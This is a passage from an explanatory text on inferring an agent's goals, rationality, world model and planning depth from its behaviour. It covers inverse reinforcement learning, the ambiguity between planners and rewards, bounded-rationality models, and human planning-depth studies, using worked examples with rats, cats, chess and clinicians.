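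Outside the laboratory, it is harder to separate these explanations. According to Rothkopf and Hayhoe, as of 2025 researchers had not applied the methods that infer both costs and perceptual uncertainty to long natural tasks, and it was unclear whether the methods would scale. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) applies a simpler form of inverse optimal control to a flock in flight. It treats the equations of motion as known and the birds' paths and control signals as measured, and infers only the cost function. Such a method has no parameter for what a bird saw, so if a pigeon turns late because it didn't see its neighbour turn, the delay can only affect the fitted cost or remain as unexplained error.

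## Inferring goals when the agent's rationality is unknown

George usually covered only 39% of the distance to a target, which looked exactly like a dislike of effort. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids confusing mistakes with goals in this way by assuming that the agent plans perfectly or almost perfectly. Even under that assumption, many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

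The rat at the fork, with a discount factor of 0.9, can reach a near pellet in one step or a far one in three. If the near pellet is worth $x$ to it and the far one $y$, taking the near one is optimal whenever $0.9x \geq 0.729y$, which means $x \geq 0.81y$. An observer who sees the rat take the near pellet every time can explain this with $x = 6$ and $y = 7$, or with $x = y = 1$. Both values could be zero, in which case the rat doesn't care where it goes. With $x = -1$ and $y = -2$, it dislikes both pellets but dislikes the near one less.

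Larger problems give many inequalities of this kind. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. A reward function explains the policy if, in every state, the action the agent takes has at least as high a $Q$ as any other action. These conditions are linear in the rewards, so if two reward functions explain the policy, their sum does too, and so does any positive multiple of either.

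*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed a way to choose among them. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré set it out, the observer looks for rewards that make the agent's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and caps the size of any single reward. If only the pellets carry rewards and the cap is 10, the observer of the rat maximises

$$x - 0.81y - c\,(|x| + |y|),$$

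where $c$ is the weight of the penalty. With no penalty, the answer is $x = 10$ and $y = -10$, so the rat loves the near pellet and hates the far one. With $c = 0.9$, the far pellet is worth 0, and with $c = 1.1$ both are. The rat did the same thing in all three cases, so these differences come entirely from the observer's choice of $c$.

### What an agent's errors reveal

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

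$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of these probabilities over all the choices the observer has seen.

A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices reveal more about its values than a perfectly rational agent's do. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the agent's rationality parameter $\beta$ times the difference in the actions' values. A rat that goes to the far pellet 87% of the time has log odds of 1.9, so if $\beta = 1$, going to the far pellet is worth 1.9 more to it than going to the near one. A perfectly rational rat would go to the far pellet every time whether the difference was 1.9 or 0.001.

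However, the observer can't determine the scale of the rewards, just as they couldn't for the slot machine learner's payouts. If the pellets are worth 12 and 20 instead of 6 and 10, every $Q$ doubles, and halving $\beta$ restores the original probabilities. Observers usually fix $\beta$ at 1, which is harmless unless they want to compare agents.

### Reward shaping

Even when $\beta$ is known, very different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a cat decides at each step whether to stay where it is or go through the cat flap, and chooses each option half the time, whether it is indoors or in the garden. It may not care where it is, but if its discount factor is 0.9, the rewards in the last column would produce the same behaviour.

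| Where the cat is | What it does | Indifferent cat | Another cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| Indoors | Goes out | 0 | −9 |
| Garden | Stays | 0 | 1 |
| Garden | Comes in | 0 | 10 |

The other cat hates going out and loves coming in. Being in the garden is worth 10 more to it than being indoors, because it can come in at any time and collect 10. From indoors, that advantage is one step away and so worth 9, which exactly cancels the penalty for going out.

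The general technique is called reward shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The cat's second set of rewards comes from a potential of 0 indoors and −10 in the garden. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The agent can't change that, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently.

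Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity in one class of agents. Besides its reward, their agent gets a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and maximising the total makes it Boltzmann-rational. If the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and $\beta$, then the rewards that explain a policy are exactly

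$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and $v$ is any function of the states. The cat has four rewards, one for each action in each state. Its policy supplies only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free, the values $v$ of being indoors and of being in the garden.

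The choice of $v$ matters for predicting the agent in a new situation. Suppose there is now a 44% chance at each step that someone picks up the cat and ends the session. This lowers the cat's effective discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.5. The indifferent cat still goes out half the time. From indoors, the other cat now values the advantage of being in the garden at only 5, which is less than the penalty of 9 for going out, so with $\beta = 1$ it goes out about 2% of the time.

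Cao and colleagues point out that many methods in effect set $v$ to a constant, which assumes that the agent ignores the future. For the rat that chooses the far arm 87% of the time, such a method would assign a reward of 1.9 to entering the far arm rather than to eating the pellet. The method would fit the rat's present behaviour perfectly, but it would wrongly predict that the rat would keep going there after someone removed the pellet.

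### What more environments can settle

The cats became distinguishable when the session could end early, and this approach works in general. Cao and colleagues proved that if the observer knows the agent's policy for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the reward is determined up to an added constant. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ still can't determine the reward's scale.

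*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not "sufficiently different" if some change to the rewards amounts to shaping in both, because neither policy would then reveal the change. Observing the cat in another house with an identical flap would therefore reveal nothing more about its rewards.

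An observer can also watch two agents in different environments instead of moving one agent between them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines this approach, which requires both agents to have the same reward. That seems reasonable for two machines that one company trained on the same objective, but much less so for two cats.

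These theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Estimating the policy from a finite record can make the formula very inaccurate, because the formula contains the logarithm of each action's probability. An action that the agent takes 1% of the time in a state has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 visits to that state. Estimating its probability as zero would give it a reward of minus infinity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives guarantees for a method that estimates the policy from a finite record and then reconstructs a reward by least squares. The guarantees cover how errors in the estimated policy affect the reconstructed reward.

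### Every reward fits some planner

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a pair consisting of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and limits. A pair explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

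Their first theorem is that every reward function $R$ fits every policy $\pi$. A planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$ will produce it when given $R$, so $R$ and this planner together explain the behaviour. The one-line proof assumes nothing about the person.

Suppose George says he wants to give up smoking, but buys cigarettes every evening. Most people would explain this with the pair in the first row of the table. The other four pairs predict his behaviour equally well in every situation.

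| Planner | Reward | What George wants |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | Positive for not smoking | To stop smoking |
| Indifferent: produces George's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever George does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever George does, 0 for anything else | To do anything except what he does |
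| Does what the planner in the top row would do for the opposite reward | Negative for not smoking | To keep smoking |

The last pair works because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. If $-p$ is the planner that treats $R$ as $p$ treats $-R$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$.

Observing George in more environments removes the ambiguity due to shaping, but not this ambiguity, because the observer already knows what he would do in all of them. This could have serious consequences for someone who wants to help George. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits George's behaviour would make the helper's regret at least half the maximum possible.

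### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, even though the planner looks contrived. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object.

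Take any pair $(p, R)$ that explains George's policy. A program for the pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A program for the policy becomes a program for the indifferent planner and zero reward if we add another short instruction. If the additions together have length $c$, then

$$K(\text{indifferent planner},\, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c.$$

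The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three pairs are within $c$ of the simplest explanation. Reversing the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the pair in which George wants to keep smoking is about as simple as the pair in which he wants to stop.

These propositions are proved only for programming languages that can express the additions briefly, meaning that $c$ is small. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, and note that researchers have long disagreed about what makes a language reasonable. They acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the intended pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes an enormous program.

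Even a small $c$ can matter. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. If the intended pair were the simplest, the prior could still favour it heavily over the three degenerate ones. The propositions only limit that advantage. To conclude that the prior favours the degenerate pairs, we also need the intended pair to be considerably more complex than they are.

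Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with arguments they describe as mostly qualitative. One argument is that human biases are intricate, so a planner that reproduces their details has to contain a lot of information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

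But George's policy contains those details too, so the indifferent planner must also include them. The argument therefore works only if the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. The evidence offered for this is that human judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagree about which choices in a well-known puzzle are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one decomposition means settling many such questions, and each answer adds information.

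This seems plausible, though disagreement between judges doesn't prove that every acceptable decomposition is long, because if many are acceptable, one may be short. Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found one. They call this an indication rather than a proof.

The conjecture matters less for the reversed pair, because that pair is about as complex as the intended one, however complex they both are. Either could be a few bits simpler, depending on the language used to describe them. A preference for simplicity therefore gives an observer no reliable reason to think that George wants to stop smoking rather than the opposite.

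McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reached a related result without separating the planner from the goal. They treat a system as if it were trying to bring about some event in an environment it believes in, which may differ from the real one. Every system then has at least a trivial interpretation as an ideal agent. A policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and believed environment if and only if it is deterministic. For George, such a combination could include the belief that he will lose all hope of success if he ever deviates from what he actually does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such an explanation useful, but their framework doesn't yet include a way to compare the quality of interpretations. They suspect the answer may lie in the limits on an agent's thinking.

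### Adding assumptions about the planner

People judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they fail to get it, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data.

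One such assumption is that the planner belongs to a small family. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers an agent's preferences together with specific biases, including hyperbolic discounting. A rat that discounts hyperbolically might divide the value of a pellet by one plus its delay. At the fork, the near pellet is then worth $6/2 = 3$ and the far one $10/4 = 2.5$, so the rat takes the near one. If it has to commit five steps earlier, the values are $6/7 = 0.86$ and $10/9 = 1.11$, and it chooses the far one. A rat with a constant discount factor wouldn't reverse its choice, because five more steps shrink both values by the same proportion. If the observer assumes that the rat cares only about pellets and discounts in one of these two ways, it can conclude from the reversal that the rat discounts hyperbolically. Without the assumption that the rat cares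 only about pellets, the reversal might instead occur because the rat likes the near arm once it gets there.

The observer can also learn the planner from tasks in which the goal is known. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (under review in 2019) studied this method and another that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. For example, George might play games for points while a neural network learns how he turns different scoring rules into moves. The observer would then hold this planner fixed and infer his goals in other settings. If George plays differently when the scoring changes, he can't have the indifferent planner, and if he tends to score well, he can't have the reversed one. But this method assumes that George wants points and that he plans for his health the same way he plans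 in a game.

An agent's reasoning can sometimes provide evidence about its goals that its policy does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has an excellent hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she expected to win or lose.

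An observer who inspects the agent's internals has to know what the quantities there represent. A variable called "probability of winning" in a program may represent something else, and brains don't have labelled variables. Watching Alice in other games would be easier, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who infers her goals from those games is already relying on normative assumptions about her.

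### Fitting the limits instead of the goal

In some settings, people know what the agent ought to want and would like to know how it falls short. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the parameters of the planner and the reward into those the investigator sets and those inferred from the data. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets the planner and infers the reward, while inverse rational control also infers beliefs. In the paper's main example, the investigator sets the reward and infers three limits on how the agent processes information.

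Flexibility is how readily the agent departs from its default actions to gain value. If the defaults are equally likely, flexibility works like an inverse temperature. Optimism is how strongly the agent favours views of the world in which it does well. Adaptivity is how willingly the agent revises its beliefs when the evidence is surprising.

In one simulation, a doctor tests a patient repeatedly and then declares the patient ill or healthy. The doctor's reward falls by 1 for each test, rises by 10 for a correct diagnosis and falls by 36 for a wrong one. The tests are 70% accurate, though the doctor doesn't know this for certain, and half the patients are ill. A neutral doctor declares a patient ill after three positive tests, when the probability of illness is 93%.

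An optimistic doctor and a doctor with low adaptivity both act after two positive tests, when the true probability of disease is only 84%. The optimistic doctor overrates the tests. If she thinks they are 80% accurate, for example, she will put the probability at 94%. The doctor with low adaptivity reads the evidence correctly but requires less of it. The method could distinguish the two doctors using 1,000 simulated records.

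Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumed that both doctors were rational, so it explained their haste by inferring that they cared less about mistakes than they did. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. The method underestimated this ratio by a similar amount for both doctors, inferring 2.70 for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 for the one with low adaptivity, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3.

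Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to real decisions about whether to order brain scans, using records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. On their scale, where zero is neutral, the clinicians' optimism was 0.26 for all patients, 0.0017 for those with a genetic risk factor, 0.0011 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. The last three values are so close to neutral that the differences between them probably mean little.

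The contrast with the overall figure is larger, but it depends on the rewards that Jarrett and colleagues chose. They set a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty about a patient. The model has no parameter for how much clinicians value certainty for different patients, so if they value it more for older patients, the model may record this as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues describe their parameters as an "as if" account of behaviour and don't claim to explain how clinicians think.

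### Small errors in the planner

An observer's model of how an agent plans will always be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much such errors change the inferred reward. Assuming the wrong inverse temperature changes only the scale of a single agent's inferred rewards, so the order of its inferred preferences stays the same.

An error in the discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose a rat with $\gamma = 0.99$ is indifferent between a small pellet now and a large one 100 steps away. The large pellet must be worth $1/0.99^{100} = 2.7$ small ones. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.98$ will infer that it is worth 7.5. If the observer then has to choose between giving the rat five small pellets immediately and giving it one large one immediately, they will wrongly choose the large one, although their discount factor was off by only 1%. Observing the rat for longer would only make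 the observer more confident of the wrong figure.

Two planners can also behave almost identically and still lead an observer to infer very different rewards. Suppose Amy values one option 20 units more than another and has an inverse temperature of 1. If she were exactly Boltzmann-rational, she would choose the worse option about twice in a billion trials, but her finger slips once in a thousand. An observer whose model of her planner omits slips will attribute all her errors to a weak preference and estimate the difference at $\ln 999 = 6.9$, about a third of the true value. The estimate is this far off even though the assumed planner and the real one disagree on only 0.1% of trials, because the inference relies on those trials.

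Systematic errors can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a rat values the far pellet more but turns into the near arm 90% of the time out of habit. Fitting a Boltzmann-rational model to its choices gives the near arm a value 2.2 higher than the far one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a misspecified model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Before relying on an inferred reward, an observer can therefore repeat the inference with several plausible planners and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

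### What behaviour shows about an agent's world model

So far the observer has known how the environment works and assumed that the agent knows it too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the agent pursues its goal optimally and that the observer knows this goal but not the agent's world model. They ask how well the agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in new conditions. They represent the world model as a set of causal equations that can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the world.

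They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it has been observed. Training might produce this in an AI system, because the system would see the results of its decisions.

One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of them have healthy blood pressure. The system and the observer both know how often each treatment works in patients with healthy and unhealthy blood pressure. The system then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that makes blood pressure healthy. The table shows two world models that fit everything known so far.

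| Treatment | Works if blood pressure is naturally healthy | Works if it is unhealthy | Everyone on the drug, first model | Everyone on the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| B | 2 in 2 | 1 in 3 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first model will choose B in the new clinic, and one with the second will choose A. Since the two systems behaved identically before, the observer can't tell from that earlier behaviour which model a system has.

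The observer can still work out limits on how often each treatment succeeds. Two kinds of patient had healthy blood pressure all along, and A works for one of them. The data don't show how the other three kinds would respond to A once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so A could work for one to four of the five kinds. By the same reasoning, B could work for two to five. The system may therefore believe that B's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower than A's and 80 points higher. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

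The range would be narrower if healthy blood pressure had been common in the data. Suppose 90% of patients have it naturally, and A works for 30% of them and B for 80%. With everyone on the drug, A would work for between 27% and 37% of patients and B for between 72% and 82%. B does better in every world model that fits the data, so the observer can be sure that the system will choose it. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. When the condition fails, there are always two world models that fit the data and favour different decisions, so no better analysis of the same behaviour could settle which one the system will choose. They also show that behaviour alone can't establish whether a system believes its decisions to be fair or harmful.

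Behaviour across more tasks can reveal more of an agent's world model. Bellot and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that a system able to solve tasks in many environments can be described by a causal world model. A choice between gambles helps show why competence requires such knowledge. Suppose a rat has learned that one lever produces a pellet with probability $p$ and that another produces the same pellet with probability $q$. If an experimenter lets it choose between them, a rational rat presses whichever lever it thinks is more likely to produce a pellet. How much it likes the food makes no difference, because both levers give the same food.

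If the experimenter raises $q$ from one session to the next, the value of $q$ at which the rat switches levers shows what it believes $p$ to be. A rat that chooses correctly at every $q$ must switch where $q$ equals the true $p$, so an observer could infer $p$ from its choices alone. But if the rat only faces $q = 0.1$, it can choose perfectly while knowing only that $p$ is above 0.1.

The switching point is reliable only if the rat chooses rationally. A rat that prefers the left side will switch too early or too late, but the experimenter can detect this by swapping the levers. The corresponding test for the medical system is to give it simulated patients who take the blood pressure drug and see which treatment it chooses before it treats real patients.

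## Planning depth from moves and thinking time

A Boltzmann-rational agent's error rate depends only on how much better the best action is than the alternatives, not on how hard it is to find. Suppose Amy plays chess and meets two kinds of position equally often. In both, one move wins a queen and the only tempting alternative wins nothing. In the easy kind she can take the queen immediately, but in the hard kind she has to see three moves ahead. The Boltzmann model predicts the same error rate in both because the same amount is at stake. If she errs in 1% of the easy positions and 50% of the hard ones, the best-fitting Boltzmann model predicts about 25% in each.

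*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) makes this objection with a maze that contains a blue star and an orange one. The agent goes to the orange star when both are available. But if the route to the orange star becomes harder to find while staying the same length, the agent goes to the blue one. Because the rewards and distances haven't changed, a preference for orange plus random noise doesn't explain the switch, but a limited inference budget does if the agent looks only a few steps ahead.

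An observer could instead fit a separate inverse temperature to each kind of position. That would match Amy's error rates, but the observer couldn't use it to predict which new positions she will find hard.

### Short-sighted or impatient

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can look like one that prefers earlier rewards. Suppose a rat can eat one pellet now or three pellets two steps later, and it chooses the one pellet. It may plan only one step ahead and so count only the reward from its next action. Or it may plan all the way ahead but discount rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step, which makes the three pellets worth $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ to it, less than the one pellet.

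If the experimenter increases the later reward from three pellets to ten, the discounting rat will wait for it, because it is now worth 2.5 immediate pellets to that rat. The one-step planner will still take the single pellet, because it never considers the later reward.

A rat that refuses the ten pellets could still be a full planner that discounts future rewards more steeply. With a discount factor of 0.3 per step, ten pellets two steps away are worth only 0.9. If a full planner refuses $R$ pellets two steps away, its discount factor is below $1/\sqrt{R}$, which is 0.32 for ten pellets and 0.1 for a hundred. Refusing a larger offer makes impatience a less plausible explanation but never rules it out.

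The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because the short-sighted rat would prefer the larger reward if it knew about it, while the impatient rat knows about it and doesn't want to wait. Jacob and colleagues suggest that someone who knew an agent's budget could give it a hint at the start of its route. A hint could also help distinguish the two rats. If the smell of the three pellets reaches the rat before it chooses, a short-sighted rat may change its mind, but an impatient one has already taken the pellets into account.

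### The budget as a hidden variable

In the latent inference budget model, the agent draws a budget $b$ at each step and then acts on the result of a search of that size. The observer doesn't see $b$ and so has to add up the probability of the action over every possible budget:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, b).$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $\pi(a \mid s; R, b)$ is the probability that a search with budget $b$ leads to action $a$, and $\eta$ describes how often the agent uses each budget. The observer chooses $R$ and $\eta$ together to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

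Suppose that in some chess position, searches of depth 1, 2 and 3 find the winning move with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. If Amy uses these depths 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, she finds the move with probability $0.02 + 0.06 + 0.45 = 0.53$. If she plays it, the probability that she searched to depth 3 rises from 50% to 85%. If she misses it, that probability falls to 11%. The observer would learn nothing about her budget from a position that searches of every depth solve equally often.

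With many search methods, the observer can compute the sum from a single search instead of running one for every budget. These methods are anytime algorithms, which means that they can stop at any point and still return an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, and the observer can record which action it ranks highest at each depth. If every extra level takes one unit of time, twenty separate searches take $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ units, while a single search that yields all twenty answers takes 20.

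The method still requires the observer to know which algorithm the agent runs. To infer a goal and a budget together, the observer must assume a family of planners that differ only in their budgets, because any reward function can explain the agent's behaviour when paired with some planner.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. It searched as far as its budget allowed, then used a rule of thumb based on how near and how rewarding the exits were to judge the positions it could reach.

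The model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. It also predicted 44% of the agents' actions in new states, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. The agents differed only in their budgets, and an observer who relied on the Boltzmann model would have missed this difference because its fitted inverse temperatures didn't differ significantly between agents.

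The model itself generated these data, so this was a parameter recovery test, and the observer also knew the form of the agents' rule of thumb. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. If they are right, the method estimated the agents' planning depth more accurately than their rewards. But some of the errors must be due to chance, because the simulated agents chose partly at random.

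The results with real people are much less striking. In one game, a speaker sees three patches of colour and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker uses the ordinary name. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is more obviously purple. The budget here is the number of steps of this reasoning. Jacob and colleagues fitted the model to records of nearly 47,000 rounds of the game, after sorting the pairs of players by how often they won.

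The budget model identified the speaker's target 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model with an inverse temperature and 83.3% for a purely literal one. When the rounds were sorted by difficulty instead, the budget model did worse than the inverse temperature model (82.7% against 83.5%). The fitted budgets make sense, since the weakest pairs came out as entirely literal and the stronger ones as a mixture. But the literal model predicts about as well, so the data provide little evidence that the stronger speakers reasoned about their listeners.

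The chess model uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The budget is the number of positions the search adds. This model predicted 44.2% of human moves. Another model, which instead varied how closely the search stuck to natural-looking moves, predicted 43.8%, and a model without search predicted 42.1%. The difference between the two search models is about 48 moves on a test set of 12,040.

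The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as we would expect if they measured search. But the model used the same evaluation of positions for everybody, so it could represent a strong player's better judgement only as a larger budget, which might explain the result for ratings. The result for time is harder to explain this way, since a longer clock doesn't improve anyone's judgement, although players who choose slow games may differ from those who choose fast ones.

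### Depth in four-in-a-row

To estimate depth, researchers need a game that rewards looking far ahead but is simple enough to model in detail. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of noughts and crosses on a board of four rows and nine columns, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions.

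Their model of a player combines an evaluation with a search. The evaluation counts patterns on the board, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to make four, multiplies each count by a weight, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's. The search explores the most promising line first. Suppose the evaluation gives Amy's two candidate moves values of 2.3 and 1.8. The search starts with the first move, where the opponent's possible replies would leave her with 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for her, so the value of the first move drops to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the search explores it next.

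The model has ten parameters, which Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) list in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. Five are the weights in the evaluation. The others include a threshold for discarding weak moves, the probability that the search stops after each round, and the probability that the player overlooks a pattern. If the stopping probability is 0.01, the search lasts 100 rounds on average. Halving that probability doubles the average number of rounds but increases the depth by much less, because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with depth.

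The observer calculates planning depth by running the fitted model, rather than fitting depth as one of the ten parameters. After fitting the model to a player's moves, the observer runs it ten times on each of 5,482 standard positions. In each run, the observer measures the length of the line with the best moves for both sides, according to the model. The average length is the player's planning depth. This lets the observer compare players on the same positions, even if their own games went very differently.

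Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. The players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. They also overlooked fewer patterns, but their pattern weights got no better. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of the 90 rating points they gained, and better attention for 46. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth, attention and pattern weights all improved with experience. The mobile users' weights had more room to improve because they started out worse than the laboratory players'.

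In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as expected if it measures how much people compute, but they didn't play any better. In the fitted model, players with 20 seconds also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. That could be true, perhaps because people relax when they have more time, but it would mean that the time limit affected two parameters at once. The experiment therefore doesn't test the depth estimate as well as one that changed depth alone.

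Most people's estimated depth is between 4 and 6, which is higher than players report and higher than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons not to take the figure literally. Noise in the evaluation builds up along a sequence of moves, so the model plans the later moves only loosely. The model also stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has settled. The difference between two players' estimated depths is therefore more reliable than either estimate.

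### Beginners, puzzles and patients

People may look far fewer moves ahead in a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested over 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Their model of a newcomer looks one move ahead. It scores each resulting position by how far it advances the player's own aim and blocks the opponent's, then chooses a move with some randomness.

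In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of some of the games and, without playing, judged how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win. The one-move model made the same judgements by simulating about six games against itself. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgements, about as much as any model could, given the noise in those judgements. A model that searched about five moves deep and used a more refined evaluation accounted for 65%. Making the one-move model search deeper, with no other change, also worsened its fit.

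This doesn't contradict the four-in-a-row results. To judge whether a game is fair, people may have to imagine several whole games, and the deeper model needs about 500 times as many evaluations to do that. Someone could look one move ahead while imagining a game and further ahead while playing it. Collins and colleagues report that their one-move model also generally captures how newcomers choose moves. But the one move in their model and the 4 to 6 in the four-in-a-row model are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much depth people gain with practice.

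Depth may also vary from one problem to the next. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), 65 people traced paths through grids on their phones to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Each problem had a minimum depth from 1 to 8, which was the number of gems a player had to plan ahead to avoid a dead end. At depth 1, always going to the nearest gem was enough.

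Eluchans and colleagues recorded how many gems people collected before they first turned back, and compared these counts with those of eight simulated planners, each planning to a different depth. In every group of problems, the planner that most often fitted best had the minimum depth that group required. They concluded that people plan only as deeply as a problem requires.

The conclusion depends on how the planners make mistakes. No problem had more than eight gems, so a planner of depth 8 considers all of them and never fails. Every human failure, even on an easy problem, therefore counts heavily against it. When Eluchans and colleagues let the planners make random moves, the fit improved, and the adaptive planner was no longer distinguishable from one that always planned eight gems ahead. The fitted rate of random moves also rose with the depth of the problem. People may have adapted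 their depth, or they may have planned deeply every time and made more mistakes on the harder problems.

Holton and colleagues used four-in-a-row to study 10 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain linked to planning. These patients played worse than 8 patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. According to the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns than either group ($p = 0.002$ and $p = 0.001$). The evidence for shallower planning is weaker. Their estimated depth was lower than that of the other patients ($p = 0.013$) but not clearly lower than that of the healthy group ($p = 0.073$). These tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

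A lower estimated depth in the patients may reflect impatience rather than shallow planning. Holton and colleagues point out that such damage sometimes makes people discount the future steeply. The four-in-a-row model has no discount factor, so if a patient saw a distant win but gave it little weight, fitting the model would probably underestimate how deeply the patient had searched. An observer would need something like the offer of ten pellets to distinguish impatience from shallow planning.

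### What thinking time adds

A record of moves alone doesn't show whether a player found a good move by searching or saw it immediately. If Amy takes 40 seconds over the same move that Rich plays in two, an observer has some reason to think Amy searched more. But players also choose how long to think, so Amy may simply have expected more thought to improve her move.

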